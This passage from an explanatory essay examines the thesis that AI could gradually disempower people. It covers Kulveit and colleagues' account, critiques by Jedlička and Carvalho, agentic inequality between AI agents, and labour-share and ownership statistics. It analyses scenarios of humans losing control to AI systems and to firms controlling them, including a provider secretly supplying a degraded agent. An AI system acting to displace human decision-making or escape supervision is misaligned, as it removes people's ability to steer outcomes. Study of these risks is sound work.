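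Regulation could also require people to make certain decisions, or stop AI systems from owning assets. Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces output, the more firms gain by evading it. Countries that reject these rules may also grow faster than those that adopt them. Still, stopgaps can last a long time, as limits on working hours have in rich countries, which have kept them for generations even though they reduce output.

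### What a gradual account leaves out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (August 2026) argues that people in these scenarios behave like onlookers, that feedback only makes matters worse, and that the account gives little attention to the possibility that society would notice and push back. He thinks this comes close to *technological determinism*, a view of technology much like Ellul's.

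He lists several social mechanisms that could redirect the process. People respond to what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI causes layoffs could lead to strikes whether or not AI is the cause. People also organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers later broke threshing machines, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which could make them better organisers than the machine-breakers.

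Early choices about AI could also become as hard to reverse as the 1846 law that settled a dispute between Britain's railway companies over track width. Countries will probably choose differently. Jedlička expects the European Union to absorb job losses more easily than the United States because it protects workers more strongly, so he doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world.

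He calls the most extreme case a *social singularity*, a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very advanced AI. It could happen even if such AI never arrived.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI reduces people's leverage, because resistance also depends on leverage. The loom-breakers had some because mill owners still needed workers, yet Jedlička himself says their direct impact was often short-lived. The New Republic suggests that AI may eliminate jobs before the people in them develop a common identity, which would make it hard for them to unionize. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need people.

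Kulveit and colleagues can accept much of the criticism, since they think people can still intervene and they propose ways to do so. Their description of the loss as "effectively irreversible" is harder to defend, because it is true only if every country and every later generation fails to reverse the loss.

### From some people to others

Carvalho thinks the more pressing conflict is between people, because even if people solve the technical problem of controlling AI, somebody still has to control the people who control it. He deliberately explores an unlikely catastrophe and devotes much of his essay to the steps that could lead to it.

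In Carvalho's scenario, governments want growth and fear falling behind their rivals, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. They also finance the leading companies, protect their secrets and limit competition among them. These companies and the state form a partnership, an "AI complex". Cheap capital and lighter regulation allow it to buy up suppliers and customers until it becomes what he calls an "AI black hole", which absorbs a large part of the world economy.

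A company that has reorganised itself around AI is also easy to exploit. Suppose the grocery chain replaces buyers who cost 500,000 euros a year with an AI agent that costs 100,000. Once the buyers have left, the provider can raise its price to almost 500,000 before the chain has a reason to rehire them. The provider could also refuse to serve the chain, or secretly supply a worse agent. Carvalho compares cutting off AI for a whole country to a national strike, except that foreign companies would own the labour on strike.

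These companies would also gain political influence. If fewer people worked, governments would collect less income tax just when more people needed help. Governments would have to get the money from the AI sector, which could demand a say in how they spent it.

Much of this depends on whether the leading companies can keep their advantage. Carvalho published a few days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that seemed relatively cheap to train. If anyone can run advanced AI cheaply, the grocery chain can switch to another agent, and threats to withhold AI become much less effective. He thinks some concentration would remain, perhaps among companies that build popular applications on the models.

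Another part of his argument doesn't depend on concentration within the AI industry. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, elites accepted democracy and paid for schools partly because they feared revolts and needed healthy, educated workers. If machines did the work and helped suppress protest, both reasons would weaken. Some powerful people would presumably still support public schools out of conviction, but the schools would then depend on their goodwill.

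A milder version of this can happen without a catastrophe. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when some people have better AI agents than others. They distinguish between whether people have agents, how good those agents are, and how many they can run. These differences compound, and people with identical agents may still get different results because some are better at using the technology.

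Suppose an egg farmer won't sell a crate for less than 60 euros and a grocery chain won't pay more than 100. If both have equally good agents, they may settle on 80, so each side gains 20. If the chain's agent is much better at guessing the farmer's limit, it may get the crate for 65, so the chain gains 35 and the farmer 5. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which stronger agents consistently got better deals from weaker ones. The chain can also run such negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once.

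AI agents could instead reduce inequality. A free AI agent that compares prices, fills in forms and finds unclaimed benefits would help people who can't afford an accountant or a lawyer. The egg farmer may not need the best agent if a cheap one does nearly as well at ordinary tasks. But the companies that run payment systems and online platforms could still decide which agents can use them.

Both accounts fit the tool view, because the chain's agent serves the chain, the AI company serves its owners, and human goals steer everything that happens. But the agency structure has changed. The farmer has less influence over the price of her eggs, and most citizens could end up forming and choosing fewer of the plans that affect them. Similarly, if a king takes over a parliament's powers, human goals still govern the country, but its government has changed. The structural view can therefore be right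 even if power only moves from many people to a few.

We could tell whether power has moved to a few people or away from people altogether by seeing what happens when one of those few tries to use it. Suppose the owner of the largest AI company decides to spend half of its profits on public parks. If she gets her parks and her company is still about as large ten years later, Carvalho's account fits her case better. If a competitor that reinvested all its profits has pushed her aside, she controlled the company only as long as she did what competition required, which is closer to the account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The first situation could also turn into the second.

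### What the figures show so far

The most widely reported measure is the *labour share*, the part of the economy's output that workers receive as pay. Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000. The 2026 figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947.

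The level of the labour share depends a good deal on how it is defined. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable at around 60 percent for more than a century. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) uses a different source and charts the share for businesses outside farming, where it fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. The recent decline is large, but figures from different series aren't directly comparable.

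AI can't have caused most of the fall in workers' share of income. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) notes that the trend goes back fifty years. In Roytburg (2026), *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco says that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI.

Economists also disagree about the older causes of the fall in labour's share. In *Why Labor's Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*, the economist Brent Neiman thinks technology has probably mattered more than the market power of large firms. He points out that the share fell in many countries with different labour laws, and generally fell most where computing and communications equipment had become much cheaper. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research by Matthew Rognlie that attributes much of the measured rise in capital's share to housing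 and higher profit margins. Changes in how statisticians count software have also affected the figures.

Wages can also rise while the labour share falls. If output grows from 100 to 130 and workers' share falls from 60 to 50 percent, they receive 65 instead of 60. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages in the United States while reducing the labour share. Rising wages wouldn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, though, because in their simplified projection wages grow at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. Their forecast is therefore hard to test with wage data until it is nearly too late to act on the result.

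Ownership is much more concentrated than income. Trammell and Patel measure this with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. Poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little value from a boom in robots and data centres.

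Private companies, whose shares the public can't easily buy, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 percent. Many AI start-ups are private, so a cashier's pension fund may miss their fastest growth. Private companies also publish less about their shareholders, which makes it hard to find out exactly who owns them.

Figures by country are easier to get. Carvalho reports that in 2023 the United States produced 61 notable machine learning models and China 15, and that private investment in AI from 2013 to 2023 was $335 billion in the United States and $104 billion in China. These numbers are already old, and they show where the companies are but not who controls them. Even a complete list of who owns the world's AI chips would not show who controls their use, because companies rent computing capacity to each other and the owner of a chip often has little to do with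 what it is computing.

These figures describe who gets the money or holds the assets, which is only indirect evidence of who makes the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring decisions directly, for instance by recording the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision.
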